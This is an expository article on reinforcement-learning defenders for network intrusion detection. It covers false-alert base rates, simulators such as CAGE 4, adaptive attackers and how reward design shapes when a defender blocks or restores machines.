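# Reinforcement-learning defenders in intrusion detection: adaptive attackers and false alerts from normal users

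## What a learned defender does with security alerts

Reinforcement-learning defenders are programs that learn, by trial and reward, how to handle a computer network's security alerts. Researchers train them to decide which alerts deserve an analyst's time and when to act against a suspected intruder, for example by blocking an address or resetting a machine to a clean state. This research is part of intrusion detection, which looks for attackers who get past passwords, firewalls and other preventive measures.

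### Why most alerts are false

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic, logins or the programs running on a machine, and raises an alert when activity matches a rule or looks unusual. Large organisations run several such systems and send the alerts to a team called a security operations centre (SOC). For each alert, an analyst gathers context (whose machine it is, what the address at the other end is, what else happened around that time) and then either closes the alert or escalates it to colleagues to investigate further. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review, so closing a real one lets the attack carry on, while escalating harmless ones uses up the attention of already overloaded people.

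Harmless alerts dominate because harmless activity does. Suppose a network produces 10,000 events in a day, of which 10 are hostile, and a detector catches 90% of hostile events and flags only 1% of harmless ones. It raises 9 true alerts. It also flags 1% of the other 9,990 events, which is about 100. The analyst faces roughly 109 alerts, and 9 of them, or 8%, are real. In general, if $b$ is the share of events that are hostile, $d$ the share of hostile events that the detector catches and $f$ the share of harmless events that it flags, the share of alerts that are real is

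$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

When $b$ is tiny, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on $f$. In the example, detecting every attack would raise that share only from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting $f$ from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. A stricter rule lowers $f$ but usually misses more attacks, so security teams tend to keep their detectors sensitive and accept the false alerts.

Real networks can be much worse than the example. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from the security operations centre of a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois, covering April 2018 to July 2022. The centre's nine staff received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, where the rule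 matched what it was written to detect but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an organisation knowingly keeping an outdated version of Java for old systems. For a defender, a false alert is any alert that legitimate activity causes, so benign triggers count as false even though the detector made no error.

The Illinois facility runs an open research network that receives legitimate connections from all over the world, so its figures may not apply to a bank or a government office. The figures also exclude alerts from software on individual machines. The network alerts could not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period, so no method of handling those alerts could have caught them.

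Newer figures depend on the stage at which alerts are counted. *ADR* (2026), a paper on a system that monitors AI agents inside a company, reports how analysts labelled the cases that two automatic stages had passed to them. They marked 49% as false positives, 34% as true positives and 17% as correct detections of harmless activity, mostly the company's own security testers at work. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that 42% of respondents met false positives 41% to 80% of the time, and another 20% met them more often. These figures are respondents' impressions, but like the logged counts, they indicate that false alerts are the norm.

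People cannot simply work through the pile. Analysts at a large internet company needed 10 to 20 minutes for a single high-severity alert, according to Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, spent 14 months inside a university's security centre, where analysts put an ordinary case at somewhere between 8 and 20 minutes by hand. At ten minutes each, nine people working eight hours without a break would clear 432 alerts. The Illinois centre received more than fifty times that on its low figure of 24,000 a day. (Its staff do not open alerts one by one, and since 2020 a router has dealt with some of them automatically.)

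One remedy is to rank the alerts and let analysts read down the list until their time runs out. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a ranking that involves no learning. It scores an alert higher if, for example, several different rules have fired on the same machine within a short time, or if the rule that raised it rarely fires. Across eight collections of alerts, a randomly chosen true alert outranked a randomly chosen false one about 92% of the time on average, against 72% when the researchers ranked by the severity label that came with each rule. That is a strong result for a simple method, and any learned defender should be compared with it. However, an attacker who works out a fixed ranking can choose attacks whose alerts always land near the bottom.

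### Learning by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, through repeated attempts at a task. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps observations to actions. An episode is one complete run of the task. Over many training episodes, the agent adjusts its policy to maximize the total reward. The usual objective is the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

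Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, cast the inspection of alerts in this form, and their model shows what each part means in practice. Time runs in periods. In each period the normal behaviour of legitimate users raises some alerts, the attacker launches attacks that raise more, and the defender then faces the mixed pile. The defender's observation is a list of counts, namely how many uninspected alerts of each type are waiting. Its action is a choice of how many of each type to inspect. If an alert of type $t$ costs $C_t$ to inspect and the defender inspects $\alpha_t$ of them, the choice must satisfy

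$$\sum_t C_t\,\alpha_t \le B$$

where $B$ is the inspection budget. With 60 minutes to spend, scan alerts that take 3 minutes and login alerts that take 10, a defender could inspect ten scans and three logins, or twenty scans and no logins, and so on. An attack succeeds if nobody inspects any of the alerts it raised, and the defender loses reward according to the damage that attack does.

Reinforcement learning is relevant because each of the defender's choices affects later ones. An hour spent investigating scan alerts leaves login alerts waiting, the backlog changes what the defender faces next, and the harm from a bad choice may appear only several periods later. A program that only sorted alerts into "real" and "false" would not need reinforcement learning.

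The defender also cannot see the true state of the network, a condition called partial observability. In the model of Tong and colleagues, the attacker knows which attacks are under way and which alerts they caused, while the defender sees only the alert counts. For example, when a user collects weather data from the web with an automated script, the detection system Suricata may raise an alert for a possible web crawl. A standard set of rules classifies that alert as attempted reconnaissance, the same category as an attacker's scan for open ports, so the script and the scan each add one to the same count. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning in security, gives stolen credentials as another example of something important that the defender cannot see. An agent in this position does better with a memory of past observations, because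 a single observation rarely shows what is happening.

Sometimes the fact needed to judge an alert appears in no log. At the university that Banstola and colleagues studied, an AI assistant kept marking alerts about "tunnels" (connections that make a private machine reachable from the internet) as uncertain. Analysts closed 15 of these alerts as benign because they knew that students there often set up such tunnels.

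### Three jobs for a learned defender

Researchers have given learned defenders three different jobs. The first is inspection, where the program chooses which alerts to investigate within a limited budget and leaves the rest. The second is staffing, where it decides how to divide analysts among queues of alerts, or when to call in extra people because a backlog is growing. The third is response, where it acts on the network itself by blocking traffic or restoring machines, possibly without anyone checking the decision first.

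A false alert does different damage in each job. In inspection, it wastes a few minutes of an analyst's day. In staffing, a burst of false alerts can draw people to the wrong queue for a whole shift. In response, it harms the legitimate user. The Restore action, for instance, resets a machine to a clean state, which interrupts whoever is using it, whether or not an intruder was there. Holding back is also risky, because an intruder left alone can move on to other machines within minutes. Results from one job are therefore weak evidence about another, even when the learning algorithm is the same.

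Defenders learn any of these jobs mostly in simulators, which usually contain an attacker (the red agent), a defender (blue) and simulated users (green). The simulated users supply the ordinary activity that causes false alerts and that a clumsy defender disrupts. Simulators vary a good deal in how realistic this activity is.

Researchers most often compare response defenders on CAGE 4, the simulator from the fourth in a series of public competitions called the CAGE Challenge. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) describes it in detail. A team of defending agents protects a model of an enterprise network for 500 steps per episode while simulated users go about their work. The team is penalized for work the users lose, services they cannot reach and harmful actions the attacker completes, and loses one point for each Restore it orders. Scores are therefore negative,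 and those nearer zero are better. The standard attacker follows a script, drawing its next move from a table of fixed probabilities based on the state of the machine it has chosen. The defender can take machines away from the attacker but cannot change these probabilities. When the attacker fully controls a machine but has not yet mapped the surrounding part of the network, it explores half the time, degrades services a quarter of the time and uses an attack called Impact the remaining quarter.

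### An opponent who reacts

That table makes CAGE 4's standard opponent a fixed attacker, which gives the agent something close to the conditions under which reinforcement learning works best. The walls of a maze don't move, so a program learning its way through one gets a better estimate of the same facts with more practice. Board games are harder because the opponent responds, but the pieces are visible and the rules are the same in practice as in the match. An attacker on a real network hides its moves and may use a tool or a route that the training never included.

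The difference shows up in the mathematics. Let $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ be the probability that the network goes from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the defender does $a$ and the attacker does $b$, and let $\pi_{\text{att}}(b \mid s)$ be the probability that the attacker chooses $b$. The defender experiences only the average

$$\sum_b \pi_{\text{att}}(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

With a fixed attacker this average never changes, so the defender can treat it as part of the environment. If the attacker studies the defender and picks $\pi_{\text{att}}$ in response, the average shifts whenever the defender's policy does. McFadden and colleagues point out that this violates a core assumption of the standard theory, that the environment's dynamics are fixed.

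A defender that performs well on past attacks can fail when attackers adapt. Suppose a defender has time to inspect only one of two types of alert each day, and that last year 90% of attacks raised type A and the rest raised type B. A program trained on last year's records will inspect type A every day, which catches 90% of the attacks in those records. An attacker who learns this will switch to type B, and the program will catch nothing. A defender who chooses by coin toss each day would have caught only about half of last year's attacks, but will also catch about half of future attacks, however carefully the attacker studies the defender, as long as the attacker cannot see the toss in advance.

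This is the adversary-in-the-loop problem, in which part of the defender's data comes from an opponent who reacts to its policy. Good past results therefore may not predict good future performance. False alerts make the problem worse because they use up inspection budget that would otherwise cover both types, and they give the attacker ordinary-looking activity to hide among.

### Use in practice

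Automated response is already common, but it mostly follows rules that people write. In Lemon's survey, 66% of organisations had partly automated their response to threats and 13% had fully automated it. The most common method was predefined playbooks, which are fixed instructions such as "if this alert fires, isolate that machine". Rice and colleagues, writing in November 2026, know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. They were writing only about response, so some company may use a learned policy to pick alerts for inspection.

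Security centres have quickly adopted other kinds of AI. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 practitioners surveyed used some AI or machine-learning tool, though only 36% had made one part of a defined workflow. Many of the newer tools are assistants that prompt a general-purpose language model to investigate an alert and draft a verdict. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common designs for such assistants on 1,247 recorded alerts, and each dismissed at least 40% of the alerts caused by attacks. Their own design, in which separate agents challenge and judge each proposed verdict, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts. This is a large improvement, but the test replayed a single four-day scenario in which the attacker could not respond to the triage. These assistants do not learn a policy from rewards on the alert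 task, but they are an alternative to defenders that do.

Rice and colleagues argue that an agent can't practically be trained to respond to live intrusions on a production network, because each mistake would interrupt real users or let a real intruder through. Almost all the evidence that a learned defender could do the job comes from simulators and small test networks.

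## Modelling the false alerts that normal users cause

A defender trained in a simulator is exposed only to the user behaviour that the simulator's programmers wrote. If the simulated users never set off an alert, the defender will learn that every alert means an attack. If the simulator has no users, the defender may learn to stop attackers in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic, as Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, after a workshop with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government.

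Researchers have simulated false alerts by drawing a random number of them for each alert type, giving every sensor a fixed error rate, or scripting users whose ordinary work sometimes looks like an attack. Each method makes assumptions about how real people behave, and a defender can learn during training to rely on the ones that are wrong.

### Random counts for each type of alert

In each period, the inspection model of Tong and colleagues draws the number of false alerts of each type from a probability distribution. For network alerts, the team fitted Poisson distributions to recorded traffic. This approach is practical because security centres already log how many alerts of each type arrive, and a defender that only has to divide an inspection budget can work with little more than these counts.

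A Poisson distribution describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate, and its variance equals its mean. Suppose a login rule averages 100 false alerts a day. With Poisson counts the standard deviation is $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so a day with 150 false alerts almost never happens. Now suppose nine days in ten average 50 false alerts, and the tenth averages 550 because a software update trips the rule on machines across the company. The long-run mean is still 100, but the standard deviation is about 150. A defender trained on the Poisson version would treat 150 alerts as near-proof of an attack. Its training would also not have included days with 550 false alerts, when it has to choose which alerts to leave uninspected.

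Working hours cause a similar problem. If a rule fires 96 times a day, all between nine and five, the real rate is 12 an hour in those hours and zero otherwise. A model with a constant rate puts it at 4 an hour around the clock, so the defender treats an alert at 3 a.m. as no more suspicious than one at 3 p.m.

When a simulator draws the number of false alerts separately for each type, the numbers also rarely rise together, whereas false alerts on real networks often come in groups. An employee who logs in from a hotel abroad on a new laptop may trigger several rules within a minute. The ranking method that Uetz and colleagues tested gives extra weight to machines on which several rules fire, which works as long as normal users cause such groups of alerts less often than attackers do. In the simulator, normal users cause them only by coincidence, so a learned defender would find them a more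 reliable sign of an attack than they are on a real network.

Count models also don't represent individual users, so they leave out the work a user loses when the defender resets a machine. This makes them better suited to defenders that inspect alerts than to defenders that respond to them.

### A fixed error rate on every sensor

For response defenders, a common shortcut is to simulate the attack in detail and then corrupt what the defender sees. *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2023) is the clearest study of this method. Its simulator is an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take and the further steps that each one opens up. Guessing a password, for example, might open up a user account. Some steps require all of the steps leading to them, and others require only one. Each step takes a random amount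 of time, and a few steps are "flags", the attacker's targets.

In each turn the attacker works on one reachable step, and the defender either waits or switches on one defence, which blocks the steps behind it. The defender cannot switch a defence off again. Each turn it loses a point for every active defence, which represents the inconvenience to legitimate users, and it loses many more points for each flag the attacker captures. The best possible score is therefore zero. A false alert can lower the score considerably, because a defence switched on by mistake loses the defender a point every turn until the episode ends.

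The simulated detection system has one sensor per attack step, and in every turn each sensor reports whether the attacker has completed that step. Let $a$ be the truth and $o$ the report, with 1 meaning "compromised". Two numbers describe the errors, the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate:

$$\text{FPR} = P(o=1 \mid a=0), \qquad \text{FNR} = P(o=0 \mid a=1)$$

An alert multiplies the odds of a compromise at that step by $(1-\text{FNR})/\text{FPR}$. With no false negatives and a false-positive rate of 12.5%, that factor is 8, so an alert is strong evidence. At 72.5% it is about 1.4. At 100% every sensor reports a compromise in every turn, so the readings contain no information.

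Nyberg and Johnson chose five values for each rate (0%, 12.5%, 25%, 72.5% and 100%) and ran 15 combinations, leaving out pairs they considered redundant. For each combination they trained a new defender with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They compared it with a "tripwire", a rule that switches on a defence as soon as a sensor behind that defence reports a compromise, and with a policy that picked defences at random. Each policy played 500 test episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

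Averaged over all 15 combinations, the learned defenders scored −50, the tripwire −73 and the random policy −72. The learned defenders did clearly better, but the tripwire was a weak baseline, since it did no better than the random policy. Nyberg and Johnson acknowledge that neither comparison policy was optimal.

The learned defenders and the tripwire both did worse as the false-positive rate rose. The learned defenders' main advantage came when sensors missed attacks. The tripwire's results then got much worse, while the learned defenders kept the share of captured flags low at every setting. This is probably because the tripwire reacts only to sensors directly behind a defence, whereas the neural network receives every reading and can act on signs from elsewhere in the graph. The learned defenders had no statistically significant advantage in the two settings with a false-positive rate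 above 50% and no missed alerts, including the 100% setting, where there was nothing to learn from the sensors. The study is therefore better evidence that learning helps with missed attacks than that it helps with false alerts.

Two further experiments kept both error rates at 10%. In one, the researchers trained defenders against four scripted attackers (one moved at random, one explored the graph level by level, one followed each branch to its end, and one took the shortest path to each flag) and against a mixture of the four. They then tested each defender against all four attackers. The defender trained against the level-by-level attacker did best against that attacker but significantly worse than the other defenders against the other three. The remaining defenders' average scores over all four attackers did not differ significantly. So a learned policy could cope with unfamiliar attackers,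 depending on which one it had trained against, but none of these attackers adapted to the defender.

The other experiment increased the graph from 20 steps to 40, 60 and 80. The tripwire beat the learned defender at every size above 20. Nyberg and Johnson suspect several causes, including training settings that they did not adjust for larger graphs. They also suspect the way a PPO policy chooses its actions, which is at random according to learned probabilities, because nobody can undo an action in this game. If a policy has a 1% chance per turn of switching on a useless defence, it will do so at least once in 14% of 15-turn episodes and 63% of 100-turn episodes. Even 80 steps is a small graph next to a company's network, so this result matters more than the encouraging score of −50.

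The experiment also does not show how a policy would perform at error rates other than those it trained on, which is the most important question for false alerts. Each of the 15 policies was tested at the same pair of error rates it had trained on, after thousands of turns to adapt to them. Nyberg and Johnson say that policies still need to be tested at other error rates.

Suppose that 5% of the machines a defender watches are compromised, and that its sensors catch 90% of compromises with a false-positive rate of 1%. Then 83% of alerts are real, and a policy of acting on every alert makes sense. If the company adopts a new remote-access tool that raises the false-positive rate to 10%, only 32% of alerts are real. Following the same policy now means acting against innocent users about two times in three, even though the attackers have not changed.

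Independent errors are also unrealistic, and they could make a defender with a memory look better than it is. Each sensor's error is drawn afresh every turn, so a clean machine with a 12.5% false-positive rate will raise three false alerts in a row only 0.2% of the time. A defender that waited for three in a row could filter out nearly all the noise. Real false alerts repeat for as long as their cause lasts, as when the outdated Java installations at the Illinois supercomputing centre could trip the same rule day after day. Nyberg and Johnson's defender received only the current turn's readings, so it could not filter out false alerts this way, but a later defender with a memory could.

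### Simulated users who do some work

A more realistic method is to simulate users and let their actions cause the false alerts. An early example is FARLAND, a training framework from *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021). Its "gray" users are small probabilistic programs that work with files, use processor time, fetch web pages, log in to other machines and exchange messages between applications. They are meant to teach the defender not to react to every stimulus. FARLAND lets researchers vary the users' behaviour, but the paper reports no experiment that does so. It does report that an attacker who imitated ordinary activity badly degraded the defender's performance, so the quality of the simulated activity matters for security as well as realism.

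CAGE 4 is the most influential example. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, released it in February 2024.

According to the documentation for TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, every machine has a simulated user. In each step, the user sleeps, works locally on the machine, or contacts a service elsewhere on the network, chosen at random from those the current mission phase allows. Local work and service requests each have a 1% chance of raising a false alert. Local work also has a small chance of letting the attacker in, for example through a phishing email, and a user who contacts a compromised service can spread the intrusion.

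A 1% chance of a false alert adds up across many users. A sample step in the CAGE Challenge tutorial *2 Agents* has at least 46 users, 19 of them asleep. With 30 users awake, the simulator raises 0.3 false alerts per step on average, or about 150 over a 500-step episode. Each attacker action is much more likely to raise an alert. A fast scan of a machine's services has a 75% chance of raising one, and a slower, stealthier scan has a 25% chance. In a step with 30 users awake and one fast scan, about seven alerts in ten would be genuine. That proportion will fall when the attacker takes actions less likely to raise alerts, but it is still far higher than in the alerts the Illinois centre received.

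In the standard format, alerts give the defender only two yes-or-no entries per machine, one for a suspicious process and one for a suspicious network connection. To find out more, it must use an action called Analyse, which takes two steps and collects information about files linked to recent alerts. The defender can also set up fake services as decoys. Simulated users never touch them, so any alert from a decoy proves there is an attacker. Real decoys are less reliable because a company's own security testers or an inventory tool that scans every machine may set them off.

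CAGE 4's users change their behaviour only on a schedule. The mission has three phases with different permitted connections, and the defenders automatically receive the new rules when a phase begins. The 1% rate stays the same throughout. No user works nine to five, runs a backup every night or behaves differently from colleagues. The rate is a setting in the code, so a researcher could easily change it, but that would only make the same independent errors more or less common.

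### What happens when false alerts follow a pattern

*Automated Cyber Defense Based on Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (Nguyen, 2025), a master's thesis at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, comes closer to the real problem. It trains an attacker and a defender against each other on a network of five machines, where the defender can block an address, set up a decoy or do nothing. The task has a clean version, in which the detection system makes no mistakes, and a noisy version, in which false alerts come only from rules about SSH, a common protocol for logging in to other machines. Nguyen also built a testbed of virtual machines with real attack tools, the detection system Snort and a scheduler that produced ordinary background traffic. There, a rule fired whenever it saw three SSH connection attempts within ten seconds, which could mean password guessing or just a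 user whose connection kept dropping.

Training settled after about 400,000 steps in the clean version but needed 3 million in the noisy one. The noise also changed the attacker's behaviour. At first the attacker tried exploits against various services, but after repeated blocks it concentrated on SSH, where its activity looked most like the false alerts. It could not have blended in this way if random errors had been spread evenly over all sensors. Real false alerts also cluster around particular tools and services, so a simulator with uniform noise probably understates how much they help an attacker.

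Nguyen trained defenders with two variants of PPO, IPPO and MAPPO. During training, MAPPO estimates value using information from both sides, while IPPO uses only each agent's own information. The table gives the average number of machines compromised per episode.

| Attacker | Defender | Clean, simulator | Clean, testbed | Noisy, simulator | Noisy, testbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.80 | 3.81 |
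| Random | IPPO | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Random | MAPPO | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Trained, worst case | None | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained, worst case | IPPO | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Trained, worst case | MAPPO | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Both defenders work well against an attacker that moves at random, and noise reduces their performance only slightly in the simulator. They lose somewhat more machines on the testbed than in the simulator when there is noise, but the results match exactly without it. This suggests that the simulator modelled false alerts less accurately than other parts of the real system. The average share of attacks that decoys absorbed also fell, from about 37% in the noisy simulator to 29% on the noisy testbed.

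The defenders achieved very little against the trained attackers. In the clean version, the attackers took one machine whether or not anyone defended the network. In the noisy version, they took three with no defender, three against MAPPO and two against IPPO. False alerts cannot explain the rise from one machine to three when there was no defender to mislead, so it must come from the attackers, which had learned different habits in the two versions. Comparing the clean and noisy results for trained attackers therefore mixes the effect of false alerts on the defenders with the change in the attackers. In these results, the only clear evidence in favour of learning under noise is that IPPO lost one machine fewer than the undefended network.

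The defenders seldom blocked normal users. Every block hit the attacker in all but one test, IPPO on the noisy testbed, where 98% did. This measure counts only the blocks a defender made, so a defender that hesitates to block whenever it sees an SSH alert would also score well. Nguyen calls the simulated user traffic simplistic and notes that the network never changed. As in Nyberg and Johnson's study, each defender was tested under the kind of noise it had trained on.

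The more recent *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested defenders with and without simulated users on a cyber range, a network of machines set up for security exercises. It also used two configurations of an automated attacker and removed machines at random to vary the network. A variant called "Vejde w/ Noise" had the best overall average, mainly because it lost less of its score to defensive actions. It chose to wait 94% of the time, compared with 85% for the plain version and 88% for a hand-written rule. If the name means what it appears to, training with noisy alerts made the defender wait more often, which improved its average. Human operators were still the best at avoiding false alerts, possibly in part because none of the programs could remember earlier alerts, whereas a person can learn to ignore a harmless alert that keeps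 recurring.

Turning users on and off is a cruder change than those a real network goes through, such as a new tool, a reorganisation or a holiday. A direct test would train a defender on one pattern of user activity and test it on several others, including patterns with bursts and shared causes, but none of these studies did that. Hicks and colleagues recommend basing simulated users on real logs, or on statistical models fitted to them, and want simulators to include harmless oddities that actually hinder the defender. Researchers can give each machine a "pattern of life" in PrimAITE, a simulator whose development the UK's defence laboratory supported, but Hicks and colleagues point out that someone has to produce enough realistic patterns to train on. They suggest that language models could play the users instead.

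Recorded logs are also limited because the people in them cannot react to the defender. If a defender wrongly blocks an employee's connection, the employee will probably quickly retry several times. Under a rule like Nguyen's, three attempts in ten seconds are enough to raise another alert. That alert would seem to justify the block, and a defender trained on replayed logs would never have encountered this.

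## Setting the reward when most alerts are false

Training discourages a defender from wrongly blocking an employee if the reward falls when the employee loses work. If nothing in the reward depends on the employee, the mistake has no effect on training.

### How a false alert changes the policy

Suppose a response defender in a simulator receives an alert about a suspicious process on an employee's laptop and orders a Restore. If the alert was false, the employee cannot work while the laptop resets, and the simulator subtracts points for the lost work. The training algorithm compares the points that followed the Restore with those the defender had predicted. Because the result was worse, the algorithm makes Restore slightly less likely the next time the same observation comes up.

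A real intrusion can produce exactly the same observation, so the adjustment also makes the defender less likely to act on real intrusions. Over many episodes, the policy learns whichever action earns the higher average reward across all the alerts that look alike, and when most of those are false, the false ones dominate the average. The best policy may be to ignore that kind of alert if the penalty for interrupting users is high, or to reset machines constantly if the penalty is low or missing.

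A defender can also become passive when acting would earn more reward. An untrained policy picks actions almost at random, and a random Restore nearly always hits a clean machine, so Restore looks like a bad choice early in training. A policy that has almost stopped using Restore then gets too little experience to learn when it helps.

Some rewards even favor doing nothing. Yawning Titan is a simple simulator in which an attacker spreads from machine to machine. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) shows that one of its stock rewards gives the defender half a point for doing nothing, deducts a point for restoring a machine, and penalizes compromised machines only once the attacker holds more than 30% of the network. On a network of 50 machines, the attacker could hold 15 while an idle defender kept gaining points. Bates and colleagues did not train defenders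 with this reward, so they did not test whether it makes them passive in practice.

### When acting is worth the cost

Let $p$ be the probability that an alert is real, $c$ the cost of acting on a false one, and $L$ the loss that acting prevents when the alert is real. The expected cost of acting is $(1-p)c$ and the expected cost of waiting is $pL$, so acting is better when

$$pL > (1-p)c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

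In the earlier example of a day with 9 real alerts and 100 false ones, $p$ is 8.3%. If $c=1$ and $L=12$, the threshold is 1/13, or 7.7%, so the defender should act. Acting on all 109 alerts incurs a penalty of 100 and prevents losses of 108. If $L$ is 10 instead, the threshold is 9.1% and the defender should wait, because acting incurs the same penalty but prevents losses of only 90. The designer usually has to guess $L$, and a small change in it determines whether the defender responds to all of these alerts or to none.

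Suppose that false alerts double to 200 while the number of attacks stays the same. The chance that an alert is real falls to 4.3%, and waiting is better in both cases. Acting would be better only if $L$ were above 22. A defender trained with $L=12$ before the increase would probably keep acting because the alerts look the same, losing 200 on false alerts to prevent losses of 108.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

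- **Acting is free when the alert is real.** Restore interrupts the user either way. If the defender pays $c$ every time, the threshold becomes $c/L$, and the answer for $L=12$ flips to waiting, because acting on all 109 alerts costs 109 and saves 108.
- **Acting always stops the attack.** If Restore works only half the time, $L$ is effectively halved.
- **The defender decides once, with no chance to find out more.** If a quick check could clear half of the 100 false alerts, the chance that a remaining alert was real would rise to 15%, and acting would pay at either value of $L$.
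- **The attacker does not react.** An attacker who knows the threshold can choose methods whose alerts stay below it.

Inspection works differently, because the harm from a false alert is the time it takes from other alerts. The model of Tong and colleagues does not penalize false alerts separately, since the inspection budget already limits the defender. If each alert is a separate attack or a false alarm, the defender uses its budget best by starting with the alerts that have the highest $pL$ per minute of work. With $L=12$ for both types, a login alert that is real 8% of the time and takes ten minutes is worth 0.096 per minute, while a scan alert that is real 1% of the time and takes three minutes is worth 0.04. This defender has no reason to leave its budget unused, but it may never inspect the scan alerts.

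### Choosing the moment to act

A defender can usually wait for more evidence, but waiting may give an intruder more time. Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, treat this as an optimal stopping problem, which means choosing when to take an action that ends a process. In their model, the defender watches a company's gateway to the internet and can block all outside access once. Each step lasts 30 seconds, and an attack that has not yet started has a 20% chance of starting in each step. The defender earns 10 points for every step of normal service and loses 100 for every step in which it leaves an attack running. Blocking the gateway earns 100 points during an attack and loses 100 if no attack has started.

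The defender sees only counts of alerts and login attempts. From these it could in principle calculate its belief, which is the probability that an attack is under way given everything observed so far. Hammar and Stadler prove that an optimal policy is to block as soon as the belief reaches a fixed threshold. The theorem does not give the threshold, which depends on the rewards, how often attacks start and how clearly the alerts reveal them. For a small example in which the defender sees a single alert count between 0 and 5, they computed a threshold of about 0.357.

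The simple formula reproduces that number if the choice is between blocking now and blocking one step later. If no attack is under way, blocking now scores −100. Waiting earns 10, and the later block then scores 100 with probability 0.2 and −100 with probability 0.8, for an average total of −50. Blocking too soon therefore costs 50. If an attack is under way, blocking now scores 100, while waiting scores −90 and then 100, so the delay costs 90. The threshold is

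$$\frac{c}{c+L} = \frac{50}{50+90} \approx 0.357$$

Looking one step ahead is enough here because attacks start so often. Once the belief reaches 0.357, it will stay above that level at the next step even if the next alert count is reassuring, so a defender who waits will want to block then anyway. In a network where attacks are rare, blocking the gateway would give up far more normal service, and the defender should be much surer of an attack before blocking.

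Hammar and Stadler trained defenders with PPO. To estimate how many alerts to expect with and without an attack, they ran a virtual copy of a company network for 11,000 steps, with three programs acting as clients. The learned defenders scored close to a defender who knew exactly when the attack began, while a rule that blocked at the first alert acted too early in 80% of episodes. The learned policies blocked with high probability once the total number of alerts passed about 130, without calculating the probability that an attack had begun. That threshold depends on how many false alerts the three client programs caused, so busier clients would push the count past it sooner even without an attack.

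A follow-up, *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021), gives the defender up to three actions in a fixed order: revoking user certificates, blocking addresses that have raised alerts, and blocking the gateway. Under the extra condition that, roughly, higher alert counts always point more strongly to an attack, the best policy has a separate threshold for each action. These thresholds never fall from one action to the next, so the defender needs at least as much certainty to block the gateway as to revoke certificates. Real false alerts can break the condition. If a software update causes 550 false alerts in a day, as in the earlier example, and attacks never cause more than 200, then a count of 550 points to the update, and a defender that acts above a fixed count will act at the wrong time.

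Both studies used fixed attackers, and the defender chose only when to act, never which action to take.

### What CAGE 4 charges for

CAGE 4 has no specific penalty for acting on a false alert. Its penalties for lost work, unreachable services and successful attacks vary by network zone and mission phase, according to TTCP's documentation. The team receives the same penalty when a user connects to a compromised service as it does for an Impact. The table compares the penalties in three of the zones during the first phase and the phase when Mission A is active.

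| Zone | Phase | Local work fails | Service out of reach | Impact or compromised service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Both | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Restricted Zone A | First | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Restricted Zone A | Mission A | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Operational Zone A | First | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Operational Zone A | Mission A | −10 | 0 | −10 |

A mistaken Restore loses points when it interrupts users. The machine is unavailable for the five steps that Restore takes. If its user tries to do local work in two of those steps, the team loses 2 points in the first phase, but 20 in Operational Zone A during Mission A. Restoring a server can lose more points, because it may cut off users elsewhere. The documentation lists no penalty for the Restore order itself, but Rice and colleagues found that the code deducts a point each time.

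These penalties imply how probable a real intrusion must be before the defender should act. Suppose that a Restore always makes two local tasks fail and, if the intruder is real, prevents five Impacts. The user loses the work either way, so the threshold is $c/L$. At headquarters it is 2/15, or 13%. In Operational Zone A it is 40% both in the first phase (2/5) and during Mission A (20/50). The tenfold increase in both penalties makes the zone matter more than other zones, but does not change how readily the defender should reset machines there. In Restricted Zone A the threshold drops from 40% to 27% when the mission starts.

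A real organisation would have to set such numbers itself. It may know roughly what an hour of an employee's time costs, but the loss from an intrusion stopped early is much harder to estimate.

### Rewarding only the outcome

Bates and colleagues question whether designers should set so many reward values. A dense reward uses many penalties and bonuses to give feedback at almost every step, and they argue that this involves arbitrary trade-offs, such as treating one Restore as exactly as bad as one compromised server. A sparse reward gives feedback only in a few situations that matter. They compared the two against fixed attackers in Yawning Titan, on networks of 2 to 50 machines, and in MiniCAGE, a faster version of the second CAGE Challenge with 13 machines.

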